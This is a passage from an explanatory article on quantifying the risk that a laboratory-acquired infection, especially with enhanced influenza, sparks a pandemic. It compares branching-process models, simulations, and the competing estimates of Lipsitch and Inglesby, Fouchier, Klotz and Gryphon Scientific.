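q = e^(−R(1−q))

Repeated substitution solves the equation. For R = 2, putting q = 0 on the right gives e^(−2) = 0.135, the chance that the first case infects nobody. Putting 0.135 back in gives 0.177, the chance that the outbreak gets no further than the people the first case infected. The next steps give 0.193 and 0.199, and the values settle at 0.203. The outbreak therefore dies out about 20% of the time and spreads the other 80%. In two-thirds of the outbreaks that die out, the first case infects nobody.

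### When a few cases cause most of the spread

In many diseases, most infected people pass the infection to nobody, while a few infect a large number. Modellers usually describe this with a negative binomial distribution, which has a second parameter, k. The smaller k is, the more the spread depends on a few people. Meehan, Cope and McBryde (2019), in *On the probability of strain invasion in endemic settings*, give the corresponding equation:

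q = (1 + (R/k)(1 − q))^(−k)

A very large k gives the Poisson result, and k = 1 gives q = 1/R. For R = 2 and k = 0.1, q is about 0.89, so the chance of spread is only 11%. (To check, 1 + 20 × 0.11 = 3.2, and 3.2^(−0.1) = 0.89.) The average case still infects two people, but 74% of cases infect nobody, compared with 14% under the Poisson model. The table gives the chance of spread from one case for several values of R.

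| R | All cases equally infectious | k = 1 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 31% | 17% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 33% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 11% |
| 3 | 94% | 67% | 16% |

The choice of k matters more here than the choice of R, and k is hard to estimate even for a well-studied disease. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* puts k at about 0.1, based on the sizes of early COVID-19 outbreaks in different countries. That would mean roughly 10% of cases caused 80% of the spread. *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* (2020) uses a value of 0.57, from French data before the first lockdown. At R = 2, the chance of spread is 11% with k = 0.1 and 39% with k = 0.57.

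Even if k is low, repeated escapes can make a large outbreak likely. The chance that at least one of n separate escapes spreads is 1 − q^n, so if each escape has an 11% chance of starting a large outbreak, ten escapes have a 69% chance of starting at least one.

The equation also ignores efforts to stop the disease. Two releases of smallpox from laboratories in Birmingham, England, show how much the response can matter. *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology* estimates R at 1.6 and k at 0.65 for the 1966 outbreak, which implies about a 30% chance of spread from one case. Nobody recognised the disease until about the 45th case, and by then a full-scale epidemic was under way. In 1978, officials quickly isolated the first patient and the one person that patient had infected, and the outbreak ended.

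The equation can also account for isolation. Suppose that R is 2, all cases are equally infectious, and health officials isolate a random quarter of them before they infect anyone. The method of Meehan and colleagues then gives a 44% chance of spread, down from 80% without isolation. If a measure such as masks instead made every case a quarter less infectious, the chance would fall only to 58%. Each case would cause an average of 1.5 new infections under either measure. Isolating half of all cases would lower that average to 1, and every outbreak would die out.

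### A simulated influenza escape

In *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, Merler, Ajelli and colleagues modeled such a response by simulating individual people. They assigned a synthetic Dutch population to households, schools and workplaces and started each run with one infected worker at a laboratory in Rotterdam. They tried values of R from 1.1 to 2.5 because nobody can know in advance how well a modified strain would spread. Past influenza pandemics had values of about 1.3 to 2. They counted an outbreak as contained if it ended within five months with fewer than 1,000 cases.

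In the simulation, the probability of an outbreak without any response rose from about 25% at R = 1.1 to more than 80% when R was above 2. The Poisson equation gives 18% at R = 1.1 and 80% at R = 2, so the simulation behaves much like a branching process in which all cases are about equally infectious. If a few people cause most influenza transmission, the simulated probabilities are too high.

The simulated response started once someone noticed an early case and traced it to the laboratory. Officials closed the laboratory, quarantined its workers' households, traced contacts, and shut 90% of the schools within 30 km for three weeks. In the main scenario, they found 60% of infected close contacts and acted three days after the first warning. The probability of an outbreak then fell below 10% when R was below 1.5, and most failures were escapes that nobody detected. Merler and colleagues thought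 containment would be much less likely for a virus as transmissible as the 1918 influenza, with an R of 1.8 or more.

In the same study, for R above 1.5, the escape could go undetected in up to 5% of runs if officials found 60% of infected close contacts, and in up to 15% if they found 40%. These figures are the chance that nobody notices the escape, not the chance of a pandemic.

The simulation assumes that the health system is watching for unusual illness near the laboratory. It leaves out vaccines and antiviral drugs, although the team expected that giving antivirals only to cases and their close contacts would add little to the effect of quarantine and school closures. In the simulation, when R was below 1.5, a laboratory in rural Wales was three to five times less likely to cause an outbreak than one in London.

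Success against SARS is weak evidence that contact tracing and quarantine would stop influenza. After the 2003 escape in Singapore, officials identified 84 contacts, quarantined 25 of them, and found no further infections. Contact tracers have less time with influenza because it causes symptoms in a day or two, while SARS can take up to ten days. They also miss more cases, because people without symptoms may cause up to half of influenza's spread but hardly ever spread SARS.

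### Testing laboratory workers

Routine tests could detect an infected worker who feels well. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) simulated a network of 1,000 people, 20 of them laboratory workers. People had eight close contacts on average, but a few had many more. One worker caught a virus resembling the original strain of SARS-CoV-2, with an R of about 2, and the simulation followed the next 100 days. The table gives the probability of 50 or more infections.

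| Tests per worker per week | Favourable assumptions: 80% peak sensitivity, one day to isolation | Pessimistic assumptions: 50% peak sensitivity, two days to isolation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 42% |
| 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 16% | 24% |
| 5 | 12% | 19% |

The 42% lies between the branching-process results for k = 1 and k = 0.1, as one might expect in a network where a few people have far more contacts than the rest. Only 32% of the outbreaks that reached 50 infections were still growing at the end. The product of the two figures, 13%, is not the chance of a pandemic, because an outbreak in a closed network of 1,000 people may stop growing when it has few people left to infect, which would not happen so soon in a city.

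The study is more useful for comparing testing schedules, but it assumes that tests never give a false positive. If a test wrongly flagged one healthy worker in 200, weekly tests of 20 workers would produce about five false alarms a year. At an infection rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year, that is about 2,600 false alarms for every real infection, so a laboratory would need a second test before it acted on a positive result. Cohen and colleagues raise this problem and recommend confirmatory tests.

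### Multiplying the two factors

Lipsitch and Inglesby combined an infection rate with a chance of spread in 2014, for research meant to create new influenza strains that are both virulent and transmissible. They took 0.2% per laboratory-year from the select-agent record and a 5% to 60% chance of spread from simple models. Lipsitch and Galvani had used the same range and attributed it to branching processes. At R = 1.5, the equations above give nearly the same range, from 7% if a few cases cause most of the spread to 58% if all cases are equally infectious. The multiplication is

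0.2% × 5% = 0.01% per laboratory-year

0.2% × 60% = 0.12% per laboratory-year, which they round to 0.1%.

The estimated chance of starting a pandemic is therefore between 0.01% and 0.1% per laboratory-year. With the NIAID infection rate of about 1% per full-time worker-year, the same method gives a chance of 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year.

These ranges account for uncertainty in the chance of spread but not in the infection rate. The 0.2% estimate is based on four infections, which are compatible with any rate from 0.05% to 0.5% per laboratory-year. If both factors vary, the result ranges from 0.0025% to 0.3%, a 120-fold difference instead of a 12-fold one.

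The two factors must also describe the same kind of infection. The 0.2% covers only infections that went undetected or unreported. Officials respond late to such infections, so an estimate of the chance of spread that assumes a prompt response would be too low. An analyst who wants to account for quick isolation should start from the rate of all infections, including those the laboratory noticed at once.

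### From a pandemic to expected deaths

To estimate deaths, Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of about 7 billion people, the same range as in past influenza pandemics, and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. The 60% figure is close to the fatality rate among known human cases of H5N1 avian influenza. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) corrects an arithmetical error in their article, and the corrected death toll is 20 million to 1.6 billion. Multiplying by the chance of a pandemic gives an expected 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. With the NIAID rate, the result is 8,000 to 10 million deaths per full-time worker-year.

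An expected toll of 2,000 means a 1 in 10,000 chance that 20 million people die. In a typical year there is no pandemic. The upper figure combines the highest values for the chance of spread, the share of people infected and the fatality rate, so it is an extreme case rather than a forecast.

Klotz made the same calculation with milder assumptions. He used a 15% chance of spread and assumed that the virus would infect 15% of the world's population, as seasonal influenza does. In one version the virus kills 2% of those infected, as the 1918 influenza did, and in the other it kills as many people as a mild influenza season.

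| Estimate | Infection rate per year | Chance of spread | Deaths in the pandemic | Expected deaths per year of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, high | 0.2% | 60% | 1.6 billion | 1.6 million |
| Klotz, fatality as in 1918 | 0.25% | 15% | 23 million | 8,700 |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, low | 0.2% | 5% | 20 million | 2,000 |
| Klotz, seasonal influenza | 0.25% | 15% | 290,000 | 109 |

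The highest estimate is about 15,000 times the lowest, although all four start from nearly the same infection rate. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how deadly the virus would be in people, and laboratory accident records contain no information on that.

Lipsitch and Inglesby offered their figures as an illustration and listed reasons why they might be too high:

- Most such work takes place in enhanced BSL-3 laboratories, which may be safer than ordinary ones. Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam did such work, put its risk far lower.
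- Vaccines and antiviral drugs for the workers might prevent infection or limit spread.
- A transmissible avian strain might kill fewer than 1% of the people it infects.
- A strain that spreads among laboratory animals might not spread among people.
- Biological safeguards built into a strain might make it less transmissible in people.

They also listed reasons why the figures might be too low. The infection rate is the number of BSL-3 infections divided by the number of laboratories at all biosafety levels. It comes from the United States, and some other countries have laxer standards. The toll includes only deaths, not other illness, economic damage or lost trust in science.

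Uncertainty about whether the strain can keep spreading among people could change the result most. If R is below 1 in people, the outbreak dies out, however many workers catch the virus. An analyst can account for this by multiplying the pandemic risk by the probability that the strain can keep spreading. If that probability were 10%, every estimate of the risk would fall tenfold. By comparison, moving from US standards to poor ones might raise the infection rate several times over, but nobody has the data to say how much.

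### From one laboratory to many

Lipsitch and Galvani considered ten laboratories working for ten years, or 100 laboratory-years. At 0.2% per laboratory-year, the chance of at least one infection is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%. With a 5% to 60% chance of spread from each infection, the chance of a pandemic over the decade is about 1% to 11%.

Klotz extended his forecast for the 14 influenza institutions from infections to pandemics. He used a 0.246% chance of an escape per facility-year, which gives a 16% chance of at least one escape in five years, or 70 facility-years (1 − (1 − 0.00246)^70). With a 15% chance of spread, he put the five-year risk of a pandemic at 2.5%. He chose 15% from a range of 5% to 40%, based partly on branching processes and partly on the 5% to 15% in the Rotterdam simulation, which he misread as the chance of a pandemic. The mistake removes one of his two supports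 for 15% but does not rule the figure out, since branching processes give values both above and below it at R = 1.5.

Multiplying the chance of at least one escape by 15% counts several escapes as one, which understates the risk when escapes are common. The correct method is to multiply the yearly escape rate by 15% first and then combine the 70 facility-years. At the select-agent rate, this raises the chance of a pandemic only from 2.4% to 2.5%. At the higher rates that Klotz derived from NIH incident reports, it raises the chance from between 10% and 13% to between 15% and 26%.

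The 2.5% covers only research on the three kinds of influenza strain that Klotz included: avian strains altered to spread between mammals; strains from the 1918 and 1957 pandemics, to which few people now have immunity; and strains from the 1968 and 2009 pandemics altered to evade immunity. It does not cover coronaviruses, smallpox or the thousands of BSL-3 laboratories that do other work. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The pandemic risk of an accidental lab leak of enhanced flu virus* (2020) places the 14 institutions in the United States, the Netherlands, China and elsewhere, so applying a US infection rate to all of them is a further assumption.

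Klotz found the 14 institutions by searching for papers published from 2012 to November 2018. He regards this count as a minimum, because the search would miss unpublished work and some papers in other languages. But he found only 17 papers in almost seven years, little more than one per institution, and some of the institutions may have done such work only briefly. If the average institution did it in two of the five years, the total would be 28 facility-years rather than 70, and the estimated chance of a pandemic would fall from 2.5% to about 1%.

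## Adjusting the rate for one laboratory's safeguards

The infection rates used so far are averages over hundreds of laboratories doing many kinds of work. A laboratory with better equipment and stricter rules should have a lower rate, and one way to estimate it is to divide the average by a factor for each extra safeguard. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, did this for his own laboratory, where he had altered H5N1 avian influenza so that it spread through the air between ferrets. He concluded that a worker there would catch such a virus and pass it on far less often than once in 33 billion years.

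### Fouchier's calculation

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, began with the CDC's record for 2004 to 2010, as his critics had. He pointed out that none of the 11 recorded infections involved a virus, so he put the rate for viruses at less than one infection in the whole period, or less than 1 in 2,044 per laboratory-year and less than 1 in 70,000 per person-year. A person-year here is one year in which one person holds approval to work with select agents, however few hours that person spends in the laboratory. He used the figure per person-year, 1.4 in 100,000, in the rest of his calculation.

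Fouchier then reduced the chance of infection in three steps. In an ordinary BSL-3 laboratory, staff work at cabinets with open fronts. In Rotterdam, they handle these viruses only inside airtight boxes, using built-in gloves. The boxes are kept below room pressure so that any leak draws air inwards, and the air leaves through two sets of filters. Staff also wear face masks and handle animals in pairs. Nobody had measured how much these precautions lower the infection rate, so he assumed they reduce it by a factor of at least 10.

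The next reduction was for vaccination. All staff receive a vaccine against the matching H5N1 strain, and Fouchier used the usual 65% efficacy of influenza vaccines in healthy adults. He thought this too low for his staff, whose antibody levels averaged 987 on a scale where 40 generally counts as protective against seasonal influenza. Finally, anyone who may have been exposed takes oseltamivir, an antiviral drug that prevents about 80% of infections. The result is

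1.4 in 100,000 × 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.2 ≈ 1 in 10 million infections per person-year.

He started with Lipsitch and Inglesby's range of 5% to 60% for the chance of spread and reduced it in three more steps. The table shows all six reductions.

| Safeguard or assumption | Divide by | Figure after this step |
|---|---|---|
| *Infections per person-year* | | *Start: below 14 in a million* |
| Airtight boxes, masks, training, work in pairs | 10 | 1.4 in a million |
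| Vaccination, 65% effective | 2.9 | 0.5 in a million |
| Antiviral drug after exposure, 80% effective | 5 | 0.1 in a million |
| *Chance that an infection spreads* | | *Start: 5% to 60%* |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 | 0.05% to 0.6% |
| Quarantine leaves one contact at most, instead of about 100 in five days | 100 | 5 to 60 in a million |
| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well among people | 2 | 2.5 to 30 in a million |

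Multiplying the two final figures gives a rate of between 0.25 and 3 in a trillion per person-year. Ten people had access to the facility, so the upper figure becomes 3 in 100 billion per laboratory-year, or one event every 33 billion years.

### Units and the size of the gap

Press accounts have mixed up the rates per person and per laboratory. Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk* gives Fouchier's odds for a laboratory "in a given year" as 0.0000000003%, or 3 in a trillion, but that is his figure for one person. His figure for the laboratory is ten times higher, which corresponds to the 33 billion years quoted in the same passage.

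Fouchier's starting point also depended on his choice of unit. The CDC's record had about 10,000 approved people in 292 organisations, an average of 34 each. For a facility with ten people, the upper limit is 1.4 in 10,000 a year using the rate per person-year, and 4.9 in 10,000 using the rate per laboratory-year. Fouchier used the rate per person-year. That is right if risk is proportional to the number of people, but ten full-time workers may well spend more hours in containment than 34 people who only hold approval.

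Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate for a pandemic was 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. Comparing the upper ends in the same unit,

0.001 / 0.00000000003 ≈ 33 million,

a gap of about seven and a half orders of magnitude. The two assumed factors of 100, for reduced shedding and for quarantine, account for four of them. Against Lipsitch and Inglesby's other estimate, 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker-year, Fouchier's figure per person-year is lower by more than nine orders of magnitude, because that estimate starts from the much higher NIAID infection rate.

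The two calculations are also for different events. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance of a pandemic, while Fouchier describes his result as the chance of an infection with onward transmission, which could mean that the worker infects one other person, who infects nobody. For example, if R is 2 and a few people cause most of the spread (k = 0.1), about 26% of cases infect somebody but only 11% start an outbreak that keeps growing. If Fouchier's description is right, his estimate for a pandemic would be even lower, and the gap between the two estimates wider. But he started from a 5% to 60% chance of uncontrolled spread, so his calculation fits a pandemic better than onward transmission alone.

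### The objections to each factor

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, went through the calculation factor by factor, starting with the count of zero viral infections. By the rule of three, no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years are compatible with a rate of up to 0.15% per laboratory-year. This is three times Fouchier's limit and not far below the 0.2% they had used themselves, so the absence of viral infections changes little. Fouchier was also inconsistent, since he counted only viral infections but divided by everyone approved to work with any select agent. Elsewhere, workers had caught viruses in high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom.

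They accepted that the Rotterdam laboratory deserved some credit for its extra containment. But the factor of 10 was arbitrary, and they wanted an impartial assessor to set it.

Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that Fouchier had counted the protection from vaccination twice. Many workers in the CDC's record were already vaccinated against the microbes they handled, or were treated promptly after an exposure, so the recorded infections are partly those that occurred despite these measures. Lipsitch and Inglesby did not estimate the size of the overlap. They also doubted that a vaccine or drug would work against every new strain. Some ferret experiments used influenza subtypes for which no licensed vaccine existed, and nobody can test a drug against a strain before making it.

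Some data were available on reduced shedding. Household studies suggested that oseltamivir makes a patient about five times less infectious. A review of published studies found no reduction from vaccination but gave a best guess of a 1.7-fold reduction. Together these give a factor of 5 to 8 instead of 100, and only if someone notices the infection before it spreads.

Fouchier's last factor, for poor adaptation to people, led to an argument about the value of the research. The purpose of the research was to learn which mutations would let avian influenza spread among humans. If strains that spread among ferrets are usually harmless to people, then the mutations found in ferrets are a poor guide to the next pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave an example in which a quarter of such strains are dangerous to people. The risk would then fall to a quarter of their estimate, but health officials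 who used the mutations as a warning sign would be responding to a harmless strain three times out of four. Fouchier had already argued that ferrets are useful for studying how viruses spread, provided that researchers check the results before applying them to people. That is a reasonable defence of the basic science, but it weakens the case for using the results to rank natural strains.

Fouchier also thought a 60% fatality rate unrealistic because doctors test mainly the sickest patients, and he noted that no ferret had died after catching his virus through the air. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that only six ferrets had caught it that way, and that no deaths among six is compatible with a fatality rate of up to 46%. All six ferrets that received the virus directly into the windpipe died.

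### Safeguards that fail together

The objection that does most damage concerns the multiplication. Antiviral treatment and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If nobody does, both fail at once, just as one flood can disable two diesel generators. Fouchier's factors of 5 and 100 multiply to 500. But if a share u of infections begins with an exposure that nobody notices, the share of the risk that remains is

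u + (1 − u)/500

If one infection in 100 goes unnoticed, the two safeguards together reduce the risk 83-fold. If one in ten goes unnoticed, they reduce it tenfold, and improving the drug or the quarantine would hardly help. In the NIH incident reports, nobody knew how eight of 11 infections had happened. If that share went unnoticed, the reduction would be only 1.4-fold. The Rotterdam facility has electronic monitoring and alarms that many of those laboratories probably lacked, so Fouchier can reasonably expect fewer unnoticed exposures, but he can't assume there are none.

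Some accidents can expose people outside the high-containment laboratory. In 2014 the CDC disclosed three incidents, involving anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and H5N1 influenza, in which staff had sent material out of such a laboratory in the false belief that it was harmless. Workers who receive such material have no reason to take a drug or go into quarantine, and may not have had the vaccine. For Fouchier's total to be right, mix-ups of this kind would have to cause onward transmission less than 3 times in 100 billion laboratory-years, and nothing in his letter supports a rate that low.

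A rough calculation shows how far safeguards might move the estimate if an analyst allows for unnoticed infections. Start with 0.2% per laboratory-year and grant Fouchier his factor of 10 for containment and 2 for transmissibility. Suppose that one infection in ten goes unnoticed and that officials stop all the others. The chance of a pandemic is then

0.2% × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × (5% to 60%) = 0.5 to 6 in a million per laboratory-year.

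This estimate is nearly 200 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's and about 200,000 times higher than Fouchier's. It leaves out mix-ups and uses an invented figure of one in ten, but a much lower estimate would need evidence that almost no exposure goes unnoticed.

Fouchier also considered a natural influenza pandemic far more likely than one from a laboratory, because natural ones have arisen about every 30 years. His critics' figures support this, since 1 in 30 per year is at least 33 times their estimate for a single laboratory. But the comparison has little bearing on whether the added risk is acceptable.

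### Gryphon Scientific's event trees

Fouchier and his critics agreed that someone independent should estimate the effect of each safeguard. In October 2014 the White House had paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more virulent or more transmissible in mammals. (MERS is another dangerous coronavirus.) The NIH then hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to inform the government's advisers. The firm's project page, *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens of Pandemic Potential* (2016), lists accidents, deliberate acts against a laboratory, misuse of published results, and benefits as the four parts of the project.

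For accidents, the team built event trees much like those for reactors. Each path begins with a mishap, but the tree also tracks how much virus remains at each step. The team's method appears in Gryphon Scientific's *Supplemental Information—Detailed Descriptions of the Fault Tree Analyses*:

virus released = virus being handled × factor for each barrier on the path

A factor of 1 means that the barrier removes nothing, and a factor of 0 means that it stops everything.

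In one tree, a worker overfills a tube or uses the wrong kind, and the tube leaks in a centrifuge, a machine that spins samples at high speed. Interviews with researchers suggested 125 to 1,250 spins per laboratory per year. A tube holds 1 to 10 millilitres, each containing 100 to 100 million infectious units of virus. Between 2 in a billion and 6 in a million of these get into the air. If the sealed cup around the tube fails, or the worker opens it outside a safety cabinet, in the model the worker is exposed to all the airborne virus except what a respirator removes.

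If 5 millilitres of the most concentrated sample leak and the highest fraction becomes airborne, about 3,000 infectious units enter the air. A respirator that lets through 1%, within the team's range of 0.02% to 4%, reduces the worker's exposure to about 30 units. A working exhaust filter typically passes 3 in 100,000, so on average about a tenth of a unit leaves the building. With values from the middle of each range, the same leak would put only about 0.05 of a unit into the air, so most such accidents release nothing that could infect anyone.

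As in a reactor PRA, the computer draws each input at random from its range, so the result depends on how likely each value is assumed to be. For virus concentrations between 100 and 100 million, the middle value is about 50 million if all concentrations are equally likely, but 100,000, or 500 times lower, if all orders of magnitude are equally likely. The team chose the second assumption because researchers often work with diluted samples.

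The data on filter failures were good. An Australian animal-health laboratory had replaced 98 filters for reasons other than blockage in 6,643 filter-years, a failure rate of 1.5% per year. The data on exhaust fans were much poorer. Experience at US nuclear plants implied a failure rate of less than 0.015% per year, while a study for fusion research implied 23%, and the team used the whole range between them.

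### Human error

Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, describe human error as the dominant part of the risk in the Gryphon study, on which both had worked. Most paths to an infection start with a slip, such as a spill or a needle-stick. People also fail more often than machines. In the aerosol trees, the median chance that someone would respond wrongly to an airflow alarm was about 30 times the median chance that the fan would fail. After an exposure, a worker who panics or doesn't report it can turn a small accident into an outbreak.

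According to Klotz, the study divided errors into three types. Skill-based errors are slips of the hand, rule-based errors are accidental or deliberate departures from a procedure, and knowledge-based errors are wrong judgements due to inexperience. The trees include a probability for each type. For example, the lowest error rate for putting on a respirator was 3 in 1,000, which is the rate of errors in following written instructions with more than ten steps.

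Almost none of these human-error rates came from biology. Ritterson and Casagrande found only one source they considered direct, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. They borrowed the rest from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power. The model's most important inputs were therefore among the least well supported, as in the CANDU 6 analysis, where two-thirds of the result depended on operator error.

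### From infections to a rate

According to Undark, the final report estimated one accidental infection every 3 to 8.5 years across US influenza and coronavirus laboratories, with a 1 in 250 chance that an infection would lead to a pandemic. This implies one pandemic every 750 to 2,125 years, or 0.05% to 0.13% per year for the country. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) gives the same study's estimate as 0.002% to 0.1% per year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, which the study had judged about as serious as accidents, and multiplied by four on the assumption that a quarter of such research is done in the United States. Their estimate for the world is 0.016% to 0.8% per year.

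The infection rate rests on weak evidence. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* (Klotz, 2015) quotes a draft in which the team knew of no infections over 20 years at about 100 laboratories, most of them working on seasonal influenza. To get a rate, the team assumed that three infections had happened without its knowledge. Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is 0.15% per laboratory-year, the same as the upper bound that the rule of three gives when no infections are observed. Klotz thought three was too few, because a worker who catches seasonal influenza in the laboratory will probably think it came from a family member or a fellow passenger.

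The 1 in 250, or 0.4%, is the product of a 2% chance that an infected worker starts a local outbreak and a 20% chance that the outbreak becomes a pandemic. Klotz objected that the local stage was unnecessary and made the result 50 times too low. Including that stage is reasonable, since every pandemic has to pass through a local outbreak. The 2% is more open to objection, because the team estimated it for seasonal influenza, to which many people are partly immune. For a new virus with an R of 1.5, branching-process models give a 7% to 58% chance of spread without a response.

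Klotz also used the draft to estimate the risk from avian strains altered to spread between mammals. The draft estimated that infections in a SARS laboratory were about 0.03 times as frequent as in a seasonal influenza laboratory. Klotz assumed that work on altered avian strains would be as careful as work on SARS, which gave an infection rate of 0.0045% per laboratory-year. The table compares his result with the others, on the assumption that the final Gryphon figures cover the same 100 laboratories as the draft.

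| Estimate | Infections per laboratory-year | Chance of spread | Pandemics per million laboratory-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014 | 0.2% | 5% to 60% | 100 to 1,000 |
| Gryphon Scientific, final report | 0.12% to 0.33% | 0.4% | 5 to 13 |
| Klotz, from Gryphon's draft | 0.0045% | 0.4% | 0.18 |
| Fouchier | below 0.0001% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | below 0.00003 |

Gryphon Scientific nearly agrees with Lipsitch and Inglesby on infections but differs on the chance of spread, partly because they considered different viruses. Klotz's figure is about 6,000 times higher than Fouchier's, even after a 33-fold reduction for SARS-type work. For a pandemic that kills 90 million people, his figure implies an expected 16 deaths per laboratory-year, and he argued that no ethics board would approve a human-subjects study with that toll.

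### Why the team preferred relative risk

The NIH had asked for an absolute measure of risk, but the team offered mainly comparisons. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, a presentation to the government's advisers, Casagrande (2016) describes the aim as measuring how risk changes when researchers use modified pathogens instead of natural ones.

The ratio between the two risks is more reliable than either estimate alone, for the same reason that a change in core damage frequency is more reliable than the total. A worker overfills a centrifuge tube equally often whatever virus is in it. Suppose the model uses a rate of once in 1,000 spins when the true rate is once in 100. The estimated risk is ten times too low for both the natural virus and the modified one, but the ratio between them is correct. An error cancels only if it changes both estimates by the same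 factor. An error in how often workers put on respirators wrongly would not cancel in a comparison of a BSL-2 laboratory with a BSL-3 laboratory, where workers wear them.

A ratio isn't enough to decide whether the work should go ahead, because doubling a risk may be acceptable only when the original risk is negligible. Ritterson and Casagrande concede that the lack of absolute figures left open what baseline risk is acceptable and distracted from the policy questions. The study did include a short section on absolute risk, but Casagrande told Undark that the section was partly meant to explain why such an estimate is a bad idea. Klotz disagrees and thinks the existing data are good enough to produce a specific figure.

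### Measuring errors in laboratories

Better data on human error would help with both kinds of estimate. In May 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a three-year grant of $2 million to Gryphon Scientific (*Gryphon Scientific — Empirical Biosafety Research*, 2020). A team that included Casagrande later published *Rate of Errors During Routine Biological Manipulations* (2024), which it calls the first large-scale investigation of human reliability in life-science laboratories. The researchers added dummy samples containing a fluorescent tracer to the work of clinical laboratories in Brazil, Jordan and Tunisia, without telling staff which samples they were. They also ran tests with volunteers in training laboratories at two US universities. The tracer showed where liquid had spilled, so the team could estimate an error rate for routine work directly instead of borrowing one from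 another industry.

Any such rate depends on what counts as an error. *Rate of Splashes When Opening Microfuge Tubes with Various Methods* used a similar tracer to study a single step, opening a small snap-cap tube. Depending on the method, liquid reached the gloves 70% to 97% of the time, the bench 2% to 40% and the researcher's body 0% to 7%. Opening the tube with one hand was worst. An analyst who counted every splash on a glove as an exposure would get a far higher accident rate than one who counted only splashes that got past the protective clothing.

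Official statistics have the same problem. Garbuglia and colleagues attribute 69% of incidents worldwide to procedural errors, whereas *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* attributes 24% of root causes to human interaction, which covers errors and violations. Canadian laboratories can cite several causes for one incident, and they list faults in procedures, management and oversight separately, so the lower share does not mean Canadian staff make fewer mistakes.

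Experiments also miss rare, serious lapses, such as Casagrande's example of a worker who may have been exposed and travels despite being told not to. Fouchier's factor of 100 for quarantine depends on this never happening, which researchers can't test by counting spills.

Outsiders can't test it either without access to a laboratory's records. Lipsitch and Inglesby made this point about Rotterdam, and in the United States outsiders have the same problem with the government's reviews of such research. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) recommends that the US health department share more information with the public about how it assesses and reduces the risk.

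### The Kansas animal-disease laboratory

Two assessments of one planned laboratory show how much the treatment of safeguards can change the estimated risk. The US Department of Homeland Security wanted to build the National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, to study diseases such as foot-and-mouth, which is highly contagious among cattle and pigs. Infection Control Today's *DHS Issues Report on Risks of Proposed Kansas Biocontainment Lab* (2012) gives both results. The department's 2010 assessment implied a nearly 70% chance that a release of foot-and-mouth virus would cause an infection outside the laboratory during the facility's 50-year life. That figure covered only the two most important release scenarios. After a critical review by the National Research Council, Congress required a new assessment, which considered 142 possible releases and put the chance at 0.11%.

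These equal yearly rates of about 1 in 42 and 1 in 46,000. The estimate fell roughly 1,100-fold, although the new assessment covered many more ways the virus could escape.

A second National Research Council committee found the new assessment much improved and accepted that better design plans might explain some of the reduction. It still concluded that the department had underestimated the risk. The analysts had used human-error rates that were too optimistic and lacked support, assumed that too little virus would escape, and mishandled how one failure makes another more likely. Ritterson and Casagrande add that the assessment applied a single failure rate to every type of human error.

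The committee also questioned the ranking of causes. In 2010 the department had named human error as the most likely cause of a release, and the first reviewers agreed. In the new assessment, earthquakes and tornadoes were 20 times more likely than the facility's daily operations to cause a release. If the same ratio applies to releases that cause an infection, daily operations would cause such a release about once in a million years, even though the laboratory would keep large animals infected with the virus that leaked from a British site in 2007.

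## Judging how far to trust a very small probability

The world will never have enough laboratory-years to test Fouchier's figure of 3 in 100 billion, or enough reactor-years to test a claimed core damage frequency of 4 in 100 million. A reader can still judge such figures by asking how likely the calculation is to be wrong, and how large the risk would be if it is wrong.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

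Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the condition that the argument is sound. The analyst estimates P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe given a sound argument. The reader wants P(X), which is

P(X) = P(X|A) · P(A) + P(X|not A) · P(not A)

Take Fouchier's figure as P(X|A), and suppose there is a 1% chance that his argument has a serious flaw. If it does, let the risk be 1 in 10,000 per laboratory-year, the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. Then

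P(X) = 0.00000000003 × 0.99 + 0.0001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000001, or 1 in a million.

This is about 33,000 times Fouchier's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If he had calculated 3 in a trillion, or zero, the answer would still be 1 in a million. The table shows the result for other values of the two assumed inputs.

| Chance of a serious flaw | Risk if flawed: 1 in 100,000 | Risk if flawed: 1 in 10,000 | Risk if flawed: 1 in 1,000 |
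|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 in a million | 0.1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1% | 0.1 in a million | 1 in a million | 10 in a million |
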